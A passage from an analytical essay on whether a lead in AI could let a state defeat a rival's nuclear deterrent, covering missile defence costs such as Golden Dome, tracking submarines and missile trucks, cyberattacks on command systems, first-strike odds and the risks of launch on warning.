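The defender comes out ahead only in the bottom row, and only if the attacker has no good decoys. One remedy is to put many kill vehicles on each rocket. With ten on a $100,000 rocket, the last figure would fall to about $220,000. That assumes the kill vehicles add nothing to the cost, which is unlikely because they are the most complicated part.

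Pimpale's evidence that costs could fall this far comes from the accounts of two American rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. Research and development takes up 28% to 48% of their spending, and administration and sales another 21% or 22%. Both are mostly office work, which AI might take over. The remaining 31% to 51% goes on making and launching the products, including materials, welding, assembly and some engineering.

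If AI made all research and administration free, the companies' costs would fall to between a third and a half of their current level. For a tenfold cut, AI would also have to reduce production costs by 68% to 80%, and for a hundredfold cut, by about 97% or 98%. Some of that reduction could come from cheaper parts. A star tracker, which a satellite uses to work out which way it is facing, can cost over $100,000, although its components may cost only a few thousand. Most of the difference pays for development and testing, spread over few units.

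There may be more room to cut the cost of defence products than of commercial ones, because defence products require more paperwork and staff with security clearances. For example, the Pentagon expects to spend $18 billion on 31 of the next American interceptors over the programme's lifetime. That is more than half a billion dollars each, and materials can't account for much of it. But the present interceptors cost about $70 million each, so the price has been rising.

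Pimpale also cites an index that places aerospace manufacturing in the 70th percentile of industries for exposure to AI. This is weak evidence for a large fall in prices, because the index measures how much AI could affect an industry's work rather than its prices. Real estate scores about the same, and few people expect AI to make houses ten times cheaper.

The assumption that a rival's costs stay the same matters even more. Suppose AI makes weapons ten times cheaper over five years, at a steady rate. AI would be making the rival's missiles cheaper too, so a rival six months behind would pay only about 26% more than the leader for the same work. To build weapons at a tenth of the rival's cost, the leader would have to be five years ahead, and the American lead in AI models is about six months.

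### Whether the mid-2030s is realistic

Pimpale's longer essay, *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, explains the date. In 2026 the best AI systems could reliably complete software tasks that take a person about an hour, and he expects them to handle tasks of several days in the early 2030s. This forecast looks too cautious. If the length of these tasks doubles every four months, it will grow from one hour to three working days in about 18 months.

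Designing hardware is a different skill, and Pimpale acknowledges that current AI is poor at visual and physical reasoning, though he expects it to improve quickly once companies pay for suitable training data. He also accepts that research would eventually have to wait for people to run experiments, and that mass production depends on manufacturing knowledge that nobody has written down.

Pimpale allows three to five years for construction once AI is good enough. The American Physical Society estimates that designing and building a defence in orbit against even North Korea would take a decade or more. If AI reached the necessary level in 2030, the defence would be ready by about 2035 on Pimpale's estimate and in 2040 or later on the Society's. The Society's estimate includes design work, which AI might well shorten.

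### Golden Dome

The United States is already trying to build a larger shield. President Trump ordered it in January 2025 and later named it Golden Dome. He said he expected it to be fully operational before his term ends in January 2029, according to Michigan Public's *Trump's proposed 'Golden Dome' estimated to cost $1.2 trillion* (2026). His order calls for interceptors in orbit to attack missiles during the boost phase, more interceptors on land and at sea to attack any missiles that get past the first ones, and satellites to track the missiles. His administration has indicated that the shield should protect against Russia and China as well as smaller powers.

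The Pentagon hasn't published how many of each component it wants, so the Congressional Budget Office's *Potential Costs of a National Missile Defense System* (2026) prices a hypothetical system that fits the president's order. Its estimate is about $1.2 trillion over 20 years. The Pentagon's own figure is around $185 billion over ten years, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Golden Dome Could Cost $1.2 Trillion Over 20 Years, CBO Says*. The two figures don't directly contradict each other, because the Pentagon may be planning a smaller system or paying for parts of it from other budgets.

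Interceptors in orbit account for about 60% of the Budget Office's total. TWZ's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome Cost* quotes the office's description of a hypothetical system with 7,800 of these satellites, at an average of $22 million each, that can engage only ten missiles at once. It needs so many because satellites in low orbit keep moving, so most of them are over the wrong part of the Earth at any moment. Thin air at that height also drags them down within about five years, so the United States would have to replace nearly 1,600 a year and build about 30,000 over two decades.

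With this design, engaging one more missile in the same salvo would take about 780 more satellites, at a cost of $17 billion. The American Physical Society estimates that an extra missile costs about $20 million. The defender would therefore pay over 800 times as much as the attacker, not counting the cost of replacing satellites. The ratio would be somewhat better for the defender if the missiles were launched from widely separated places, because different satellites would be within reach of each.

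Pimpale proposes putting about 100,000 interceptors in orbit for roughly $20 billion, or $200,000 each. That is less than a hundredth of the Budget Office's price. If each weighed 600 kg with its housing, as the American Physical Society assumes, launch alone would cost $30 billion at the Budget Office's rate of $500 per kilogram, which is more than his whole budget. He would need much lighter satellites or much cheaper rockets. Even at $200,000 each, the 780 satellites needed to engage one more missile would cost $156 million, nearly eight times the price of the missile.

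Still, he is right to focus on engineering. The Budget Office estimates that launches make up less than 5% of the cost of the space layer, so cheaper rockets alone would barely help, and the scheme could become affordable only if the satellites got cheaper.

By May 2026 Congress had approved about $24 billion for Golden Dome, according to KTVU's *Trump's Golden Dome would cost over $1 trillion, CBO projects*. The Space Force had awarded 12 companies agreements worth up to $3.2 billion to work on interceptors in orbit, and wanted to demonstrate a working capability by 2028. But Federal News Network's *CBO estimates Golden Dome could cost $1.2 trillion over 20 years* (2026) reported that in April General Michael Guetlein, who runs the programme, told Congress these interceptors might be left out of the final design because of their cost. They are the only layer that can stop missiles before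 they release their decoys, but to include them and still meet the president's date, the programme would have to go from a demonstration to thousands of working satellites in about a year.

The Congressional Budget Office expects the hypothetical system it studied to be far more capable than today's defences, but says Russia or China could overwhelm it with the missiles they already have.

### What Russia and China have already done

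Russia and China began preparing for American missile defences long before Golden Dome. In 2002 the United States withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, its 1972 agreement with the Soviet Union, saying it needed to defend itself against countries such as North Korea. In 2016 Congress removed the word "limited" from its description of the threat American defences should meet.

Vladimir Putin has since announced several weapons designed to get past those defences. One is Sarmat, a large missile that can carry 16 ordinary warheads. If it survived the boost phase, the defender would need 32 interceptors to fire twice at each warhead, even without decoys. Sarmat can instead carry three hypersonic gliders, which separate from the rocket and manoeuvre through the upper atmosphere. An interceptor designed to hit targets that coast along a predictable path through space will probably miss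 a glider. But the missile carries 13 fewer warheads this way, and an interceptor in orbit could still hit the rocket before it released the gliders.

Other Russian weapons bypass the shield. Poseidon is a nuclear-powered torpedo that could carry a nuclear weapon across an ocean to a coastal city, and Burevestnik is a nuclear-powered cruise missile that could approach from an unexpected direction. Pimpale doubts that Poseidon works yet. A state could also smuggle a nuclear weapon into its rival's territory in advance, which even a perfect missile shield couldn't prevent. Winter-Levy compares this to Ukraine's attack on Russian airfields with weapons it had smuggled deep into Russia. Smuggling a warhead would be a desperate choice for a government that wants to keep control of its arsenal.

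China has been building hundreds of missile silos. In 2021 it reportedly tested a glider that first entered orbit. Such a weapon could approach the United States from the south, where American radars are sparser. The Pentagon lists decoys, jamming, manoeuvring warheads and multiple warheads among the technologies that China has pursued in response to missile defence.

Nobody outside the Chinese leadership knows how much of this build-up is a response to American missile defences. China may also want more missiles for prestige, or to deter the United States in a war over Taiwan. But the American Physical Society notes that the United States was planning to have more interceptors than China was likely to have missiles left after an American first strike. A cautious Chinese planner would have wanted more missiles even if those interceptors worked badly.

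American officials see their defences as a response to Chinese weapons. General Chance Saltzman, the head of the Space Force, defended Golden Dome by pointing to China's investment in hypersonic weapons and threats from space. China built hypersonic gliders partly to get past American defences, and those gliders are now one reason the United States wants a bigger defence.

### Whether a lead in missile defence would last

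A missile shield takes years to build, and the builder can't hide it, because it needs thousands of satellites that anyone can track and large radars that stand in the open. Winter-Levy and Lalwani expect rivals to use those years to respond. A rival can probably add decoys or warheads to its missiles well before the shield is finished. It might also attack the first satellites to stop the rest from becoming useful. Interceptors in orbit could destroy the rival's own satellites, including those that warn of a nuclear attack, which would give it another reason to attack.

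A nuclear arsenal has outgrown a planned missile defence before. When the United States began work on its Nike Zeus interceptor in the 1950s, planners expected to face a few dozen Soviet missiles. By the mid-1960s, the Soviet Union had hundreds, and the United States still had no national defence in place. The United States designed a more advanced system called Nike-X, but its later national defences were meant to stop only small attacks.

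Pimpale accepts that rivals would respond, but thinks the side with better AI could develop answers to each countermeasure faster than the other side could invent new ones. That is plausible for software and design, but less so for satellites already in orbit, which their owner can't easily rebuild when the enemy changes its decoys. Countermeasures such as metal-coated balloons also tend to be simpler than the problems they create for the defender, so a state with worse AI can still keep up.

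The build-up could leave both sides worse off. Suppose a rival has 300 warheads and the United States builds a shield that it believes will stop half of them. The rival doubles its arsenal to be safe, and both countries have now spent a great deal of money. If the shield works as well as its builders hoped, 300 warheads still get through, and Americans are no safer than before. If it stops none, 600 get through, and they are in much more danger.

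That gives the leader some reason to accept limits. Pimpale doubts the leader would accept them, because a treaty would mostly benefit the side that is behind. This is true if the shield would work, but if the rival can counter it cheaply, both sides save money when the leader doesn't build it. That was part of the reasoning behind the 1972 treaty.

A small shield could have lasting value in other cases. It might stop a missile launched by accident, or an attack by a country with only a few missiles and simple decoys. The Pentagon's testing office considers the present American system capable of stopping such an attack. North Korea would have trouble outbuilding the United States, though it can probably make good decoys. But Chinese planners can't be sure that a shield against North Korea will stay small, so even a small shield puts some pressure on China to build more missiles.

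The evidence doesn't support the idea that AI could soon make a missile shield work on its own against Russia or China. Pimpale writes that defence against an intact arsenal "remains implausible". The shield he describes is for a state that strikes first and has to stop only the few dozen warheads that survive. If 30 of 300 warheads survived, each with ten decoys, firing twice at every object would take 660 interceptors. If each shot had a 90% chance of success and failures were independent, the chance of stopping all 30 warheads would be about 74%, so an attacker that had already destroyed nine-tenths of its rival's arsenal would still have about a one in four chance of losing at least one city.

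## Whether a lead could expose a rival's nuclear forces to a first strike

Destroying nine-tenths of a nuclear arsenal before its owner can fire would be very hard, because nuclear powers have spent decades preparing for such an attack. Missile silos can't move, and spy satellites can find them. But within minutes an attacker would also have to destroy missile-carrying submarines and trucks, and disable a command system built to send the order to fire even after an attack.

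Pimpale thinks the most feasible first strike would come "out of the blue" in peacetime, when China and Russia keep their missile trucks in garrisons and most of their submarines in port. Missiles fired from submarines near the coast could reach any inland target in about ten minutes, while leaders would probably need at least 15 to understand the attack and order a reply. The attacker would then have to find only the few submarines at sea. But the defender can prevent this without new technology by sending out its trucks and submarines as soon as it becomes suspicious. The attacker would therefore have to hide months of preparation by several branches of its armed forces.

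A first strike would also need many warheads. Pimpale cites a 2006 study in which the political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press calculated that destroying 799 fixed targets in Russia would take 2,890 warheads. China has about 600, too few for an attack on that scale today.

### Submarines

Submarines at sea are the hardest nuclear forces to find. An attacker might have to search tens of millions of square miles of ocean, and seawater blocks radar, so navies mostly have to listen for them. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide underwater. American submarines spread out across the deep ocean, while Russia and China keep theirs in "bastions", defended waters near their own coasts, where an attacker knows roughly where to look but has to get past ships and aircraft.

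AI could help a navy find submarines by combining signals that are too weak to mean much separately, such as a faint sound, a slight magnetic disturbance and a ripple on the surface. Lieber and Press argued in 2017 that better sensors, data analysis and underwater drones favour the forces hunting submarines. Tom Stefanick examined these technologies in more depth in 2025 and concluded that submarines would benefit more than the forces hunting them. He expects submarines to remain a reliable means of retaliation for at least 20 years.

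Pimpale summarises both arguments and accepts that Stefanick may well be right, but thinks AI could put one side many years ahead in technology. AI would have to make research ten times faster for a six-month lead in AI to be worth five years of research, and even then the leader would still have to build the sensors.

Pimpale thinks satellites are the most promising way to find submarines, because they can search the whole ocean and an attacker wouldn't need to know where to start. Radar satellites might detect a submarine's wake, and lasers can detect a submarine within about 200 metres of the surface. But a submarine leaves less of a wake if it goes deeper and slower, lasers don't work through cloud, and neither method works through sea ice. Pimpale suggests that an attacker could wait for good weather, but it would need clear skies over every submarine on the same day.

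Magnetic sensors are limited by their short range. In 2017 China developed one that could detect a submarine from 6 km away, but an attacker would need about 230,000 of them to cover 10 million square miles of ocean. Because a submarine's magnetic field weakens with the cube of the distance, a sensor would have to be a thousand times as sensitive to work at 60 km. The attacker would then need only about 2,300 sensors, but each would still need power and a way to transmit its data.

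Pimpale also considers finding submarines by the neutrinos their reactors give off, particles that no shield can stop. Neutrinos are so hard to catch that one Japanese detector uses about 50,000 tons of water. He hopes new physics could make detectors far smaller, but nobody knows whether that is possible.

After finding a submarine, the attacker has to destroy it before it gets away. Pimpale estimates that a one-megaton nuclear depth charge would destroy a submarine up to 2.25 miles away, an area of about 16 square miles. If a submarine moves at 5 miles an hour and its last known position is an hour old, it could be anywhere within nearly 80 square miles, so the attacker would need at least five of these weapons. If the position is four hours old, the attacker would need at least 80.

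A drone could follow each submarine to keep track of its position, but small drones have little power and weak sensors. Even without advanced AI, a submarine can lead its pursuer past friendly ships that will detect the drone, and crews can play recordings of a submarine through underwater loudspeakers to create false targets.

Pimpale thinks a state with a large enough AI lead could build a submarine-tracking system in two to four years. He admits that no single method would be decisive and that he is least sure about mass-producing the sensors. His estimate looks optimistic for a lead of about six months.

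### Missile trucks

China and Russia can move their truck-mounted nuclear missiles from one hiding place to another. The United States has no such missiles, so a Chinese attacker wouldn't have to search for any.

AI is better suited to finding missile trucks than missile submarines. The United States probably collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can study, and China displays its launchers at parades, so there are plenty of pictures to train an AI to recognise them. Radar satellites can see trucks through cloud, but they pass over a given area only about every 30 minutes. In that time a truck at 60 km/h could get 30 km away. If satellites passed every five minutes, it could get only 5 km away, and the attacker would have to search or bombard an area 1/36 as large.

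Pimpale says the technology for tracking trucks continuously across a whole country already exists. The United States plans to launch the first satellites of such a system in 2028.

The defender's best countermeasures are cheap. Thomas MacDonald, a researcher now at the American nuclear weapons laboratory Lawrence Livermore, analysed them in 2025, and both Pimpale and Lalwani draw on his work. Metal mesh over a road blocks radar, and cloth on top of the mesh blocks cameras. Decoy trucks force the attacker to use up warheads. Driving faster also helps, because doubling a truck's speed quadruples the area it could be in. Pimpale thinks a country could put most of these measures in place within months. Ukraine has already built mesh tunnels over roads to protect vehicles from drones.

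An attacker could use lasers to detect exhaust gas leaking through the mesh, and the defender could respond with electric trucks or sealed tunnels. Pimpale argues that the defender would end up with an expensive network of fixed shelters, which would defeat the purpose of putting missiles on trucks. Even so, the attacker might not know which shelters held missiles.

Horowitz (2026) points out in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that an attacker who has found the trucks must still send each position to a weapon, and that a truck can move while the weapon is on its way. The attacker could avoid this delay only by tracking and striking every truck in real time, which he says "places a lot of faith in uncertain technologies".

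### Command systems

An attacker might not have to find every weapon if it could stop the order to fire. The American command network consists of more than 150 systems, including warning satellites, radars, command posts and communications links. Some countries have command bunkers about 700 metres underground. AI wouldn't help much against those, because the difficulty is destroying them, not finding them. It might be more useful for tracking mobile command posts or disabling satellites. *Against racing to AGI* says that autonomous weapons could attack command posts especially quickly.

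Winter-Levy considers cyberattack the most plausible way for AI to threaten command systems, and the hardest to assess. Mythos found flaws in classified American systems within hours, so it would be rash to assume that nuclear networks have none. But these are probably among a state's best-protected networks, with several backups running different software. An attacker would need to stay hidden inside them until the day of the strike, and a defender who discovered the intrusion might treat it as the start of a war. The attacker also couldn't test its malware on the real network. Goldstein and Salib note that the weapons themselves aren't connected to a network, so nobody can hack them directly.

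A cyberattack or a strike on the capital would be more likely to delay retaliation than to prevent it. Pimpale is unsure how long the delay would be. He writes in one place that passing authority to a backup commander would probably take more than 30 minutes, and in another that it would take five to 15 minutes. Even a short delay would give the attacker's other weapons time to arrive.

Some states have prepared for the loss of their leaders in ways that don't require AI. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister, which the commander opens after concluding that a nuclear attack has destroyed the country. The letter may contain an order to fire. Russia's Perimeter system, the "dead hand", reportedly gives officers in a bunker the authority to launch if the leadership stops responding, though accounts of how it works differ. A country worried about its communications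 could copy the British method within days.

### The odds of finding everything

A first strike that is likely to destroy any one target can still fail to destroy them all. Suppose a country has 50 missile trucks and the attacker has the same chance of finding and destroying each one.

| Chance of success per truck | Chance of destroying all 50 | Average number that survive |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.5% | 5 |
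| 95% | 8% | 2.5 |
| 99% | 61% | 0.5 |
| 99.9% | 95% | 0.05 |

As with the interceptors, the calculation assumes that failures are independent, but netting that hid one truck from an AI would probably hide others. In the extreme case, the attacker would have a 95% chance of destroying all 50 trucks and a 5% chance of destroying none. An average of 2.5 trucks would still survive, but the attacker would be much more likely to succeed completely and much worse off if it failed.

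The attacker would also struggle to know which row of the table applies. To be 95% confident of a 99.9% success rate, it would need about 3,000 successful trials in a row, and it could not test a real strike. Lalwani asks what a president would do if an adviser told him that an AI had located all of China's nuclear weapons with complete certainty. To order a strike, the president would have to believe that the AI had seen through every decoy, and risk losing his country's cities if it had not.

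Besides the trucks, an attacker would have to destroy silos and submarines. In 1983 a secret American study found that, under generous assumptions, the new MX missile might destroy all 1,398 Soviet silos. But even with a 99.9% chance of destroying each silo, the chance of destroying them all would have been only about 25%. According to Winter-Levy, a single submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, so an otherwise perfect attack could fail if it missed one submarine.

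### Whether destroying most of an arsenal is enough

The attacker's willingness to take this gamble depends on what it hopes to gain. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a formula for the smallest prize that would make a first strike worthwhile:

V = (I + (1 − π)D) / π

Here V is the value of the prize, π is the chance that the strike prevents retaliation, D is the damage from retaliation and I is the cost of making the attack. Suppose D is 1,000 and I is 10. The prize would have to be worth 1,020 to justify a strike with a 50% chance of success, but only about 63 if the chance were 95%.

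The formula treats retaliation as all or nothing, but in practice D depends on how many weapons survive, and the two schools of nuclear strategy disagree about how much. If an attack destroyed 90% of China's 600 warheads, 60 would be left. Most academic theorists think this would hardly change D, while supporters of damage limitation think it would reduce D a great deal. These supporters also think the ability to destroy most of an arsenal is useful even if nobody uses it, because it makes threats more believable.

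Winter-Levy calls this a political question, since no technology can determine how many cities are too many to lose. A leader's answer may also change in a crisis, when a government that fears attack might accept a gamble it would otherwise refuse. The formula assumes that waiting is safe. If the leader believes that waiting carries a 5% chance of an enemy attack that would cause the same 1,000 in damage, the prize needed at 95% confidence falls from 63 to about 11.

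Pimpale thinks an attacker could accept some surviving weapons if its missile shield could stop them, and that a nearly disarmed country might negotiate rather than lose its cities. It might, but the attacker would have to rely on the restraint of people it had just attacked with nuclear weapons.

### When a window of vulnerability opens

Winter-Levy and Lalwani suggest comparing how fast AI progress gives the leader new military advantages with how fast the rival adapts. If the advantages come faster than the rival can adapt, a window of vulnerability opens. A very rapid rise in AI capability could open one, but so could ordinary progress if the rival's bureaucracy is slow.

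During the Cold War, an American lead in tracking submarines exposed part of the Soviet nuclear force. In the late 1960s and 1970s, Soviet submarines carried short-range missiles and had to come close to America to use them. Many had to pass through the waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain, where the United States had placed microphones on the seabed. Sound can travel for hundreds of miles between layers of water in the deep ocean, so the microphones could give a submarine's rough position, and American aircraft and submarines then went to find it.

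In the 1980s, longer-range missiles allowed Soviet submarines to stay in bastions near home. The US Navy responded by towing strings of microphones behind ships and tapping Soviet undersea cables. Pimpale quotes a commander of the US Pacific Fleet in the mid-1980s as saying "we could do a body count and know exactly where they were." The United States seems to have lost this advantage since then. In 2018 a retired naval intelligence officer doubted that it could reliably find Chinese missile submarines in a crisis, even though they were noisier than Russian ones.

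The US advantage lasted perhaps two decades. One reason, according to research by Austin Long and Brendan Green that Winter-Levy cites, is that the Soviets were slow to adapt. The United States never attacked. It could not have destroyed every silo and truck at the same moment, and Winter-Levy thinks it never came close to being able to disarm the Soviet Union completely. The episode is reassuring about how leaders behave when they have a partial advantage, but we can't infer from it what they would do if they could disarm a rival completely.

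A window's length depends partly on when the rival notices the danger. If the leader needs *B* months to build a capability, and the rival notices *n* months after the leader starts and then needs *A* months to adapt, the window lasts *n* + *A* − *B* months. The table uses Pimpale's rough estimates for building satellites and submarines, and invented figures for the rest.

| Leader's project | Time to build | Rival notices after | Rival adapts in | Window |
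|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites that track trucks | 3 years | 1 year | 6 months | None |
| Sensors that track submarines | 3 years | 1 year | 6 years, with new submarines | 4 years |
| Software that finds trucks in existing images | 3 months | 12 months | 6 months | 15 months |

Satellites and sensors are visible, so a rival has time to respond before they are ready. But a rival may get no warning of software that extracts more from data the leader already collects. A short lead in AI would therefore matter most in data analysis. Pimpale adds that a state could also disguise the construction of satellites, for example by adding radar to the next generation of Starlink communications satellites, though a spy might expose the plan.

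Rivals can also act before they notice anything. A country can cover its roads now without knowing whether anyone has written the software. Replacing a fleet of submarines in advance is much harder. Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025), who work at or with Los Alamos, point out in *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* that construction of the first of America's new Columbia-class submarines began in 2020 and should finish in 2031, and that even a modest change to a warhead takes about a decade. They doubt that anyone could modify such systems fast enough to keep up with AI, and suggest preparing many different means of retaliation, including weapons that the United States developed but never deployed. They acknowledge that this could start an arms race.

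### Whether an arsenal only buys time

Some researchers, including Fearon in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, think countermeasures would let deterrence survive even very advanced AI. According to Winter-Levy and Lalwani, Edward Geist of RAND, who wrote *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023), argues that defenders can use AI too, to design better deceptions, which could cancel out the attacker's better surveillance. He also argues that finding every weapon may be too hard a computing problem for any machine. Winter-Levy isn't sure he would go that far.

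The point about deception is more convincing, because it doesn't depend on any limit to machine intelligence. If no sensor can distinguish a sealed shelter with a missile inside from an empty one, no amount of analysis will show the attacker which one holds the missile. But to make the shelters indistinguishable, the defender has to know what the attacker's sensors can detect, and a state that is far behind may not know this.

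*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, an online essay, argues that a nuclear arsenal would only give a state that trails in AI more time. According to the essay, the leader probably could not carry out a first strike safely, and would more likely outgrow its rivals and put pressure on them in steps too small to justify nuclear war. A rival with its own AI industry could use the time to hide its weapons better or build new ones, but a rival without one would fall further behind until it collapsed or gave in.

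The essay therefore concludes that the United States probably couldn't overcome China's deterrent, because China has its own AI industry. In its view, Russia could eventually share the fate of the Soviet Union, because it has far more warheads than China but almost no ability to compete in AI. The smaller nuclear powers would be even easier to overcome, since they have fewer warheads and depend more on other countries.

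North Korea is a good test of this argument. The United States and South Korea together have about 1,000 times its economic output, yet they still can't make it give up anything it considers vital. The Soviet Union did collapse with its arsenal intact, but Russia kept the weapons, and the United States still can't dictate to it. Russia may also be less isolated in AI than the essay assumes, because it can download open-weight models that are months behind the best ones. But it would lack the chips to run them on a large scale and might not trust a foreign model with military work.

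The essay is more persuasive about the threat to a rival's influence than about the threat to its survival. As the essay acknowledges, it would be very hard for the leader to predict which small demand would provoke a nuclear response. But a country with only nuclear weapons to fall back on could still lose most of its influence abroad, as Goldstein and Salib argue.

### How fear of a lead can raise the risk

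A government that fears a first strike may make its own forces more dangerous, even if its rival couldn't carry one out. It can plan to launch on warning, firing its missiles before the attack arrives. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* notes that this can leave leaders only minutes to decide, while in other situations they might have days or weeks.

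False alarms make launch on warning risky. In 1980, according to Pimpale, President Carter's national security adviser was told in a phone call at night that hundreds of missiles were on their way. He was about a minute from calling the president when he learned in a second call that it was a mistake. Suppose a convincing false alarm occurs once every ten years, and leaders with time to check would fire in response 1% of the time. The chance of accidental war over 30 years is then about 3%. If leaders had less time and fired 5% of the time, the chance would be about 14%.

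American planners have generally preferred not to fire their land-based missiles until a nuclear weapon has exploded, though American policy allows launch on warning. Russia and China seem to be moving towards launching sooner. A policy Putin announced in 2024 allows Russia to use nuclear weapons after reliable reports of a massive air or missile attack crossing its border, and a Chinese military document describes firing before enemy warheads land. Fear of an American first strike was reportedly one of China's reasons. These changes began before anyone had an AI that could find hidden weapons, so AI can't have been the main cause. But a growing American lead in military AI would give China the same reason to continue.

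A government could also let lower-ranking officers launch nuclear weapons, in case an attack killed its leaders. Goldstein and Salib suggest that the United States might do this if it feared assassination by drones, since as far as the public knows only the president can order a launch. More states might build dead-hand systems, some of them fully automatic. These measures would make it harder for an attacker to prevent successful retaliation, but they would also make it harder to prevent a launch by mistake or by a rogue officer.

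A government can also respond by building more weapons. The Pentagon estimates that China's arsenal grew from just over 200 warheads in 2020 to about 600 in 2025, and could reach 1,000 by 2030. A first strike that destroyed 90% of the arsenal would have left about 20 warheads in 2020, and would leave 100 in 2030 if the arsenal reaches 1,000. To leave only 20 then, the attacker would have to destroy 98%. A larger arsenal is therefore a simple answer to better surveillance, but it would make a war much worse, and the extra warheads would remain after the lead that prompted them had ended.

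Horowitz argues that the states most confident in their ability to retaliate have the least reason to take risks with AI in their nuclear forces. States that feel vulnerable, such as North Korea or perhaps Pakistan, might be more tempted to automate them. On this view, a lead that frightens a rival could push it to adopt the kind of AI that makes accidents more likely.

Horowitz also expects people to misjudge the technology. They tend to trust a new system too much at first. In one experiment he describes, people with a very reliable but imperfect automated aid did worse at a monitoring task than people with no aid. They missed events that the aid hadn't pointed out, and followed its wrong advice even when accurate instruments contradicted it. After accidents, people may trust the system too little, even though it has improved. Their expectations match what it can do only once they have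 experience with it.

Overconfidence would be especially dangerous in a first strike. If an American president believed that an AI had a 99.9% chance of finding each of 50 trucks, but the real chance was 95%, he would think he had a 95% chance of destroying them all when he had only 8%. His rival could also overestimate the AI and put its missiles on high alert because of a capability that didn't work. Too little trust can be dangerous too, because a good AI might identify a false alarm in time for leaders to stop, if they believed it.

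Governments have agreed on some limits. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* notes that the American and Chinese presidents pledged in 2024 to keep a human involved in nuclear decisions, and that the American defence law for 2025 calls for the same. Sixty countries have endorsed a political declaration on the responsible military use of AI. Horowitz proposes adding an agreement on incidents involving autonomous systems, modelled on the Cold War agreement on incidents at sea.

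These measures could prevent some accidents, but they wouldn't reassure a government that thinks its rival is about to find its missiles. That government has safer options than launching on warning, including netting, decoys and quieter submarines. These make its weapons harder to find without reducing the time its leaders have to think, so even its rival has reason to prefer them.
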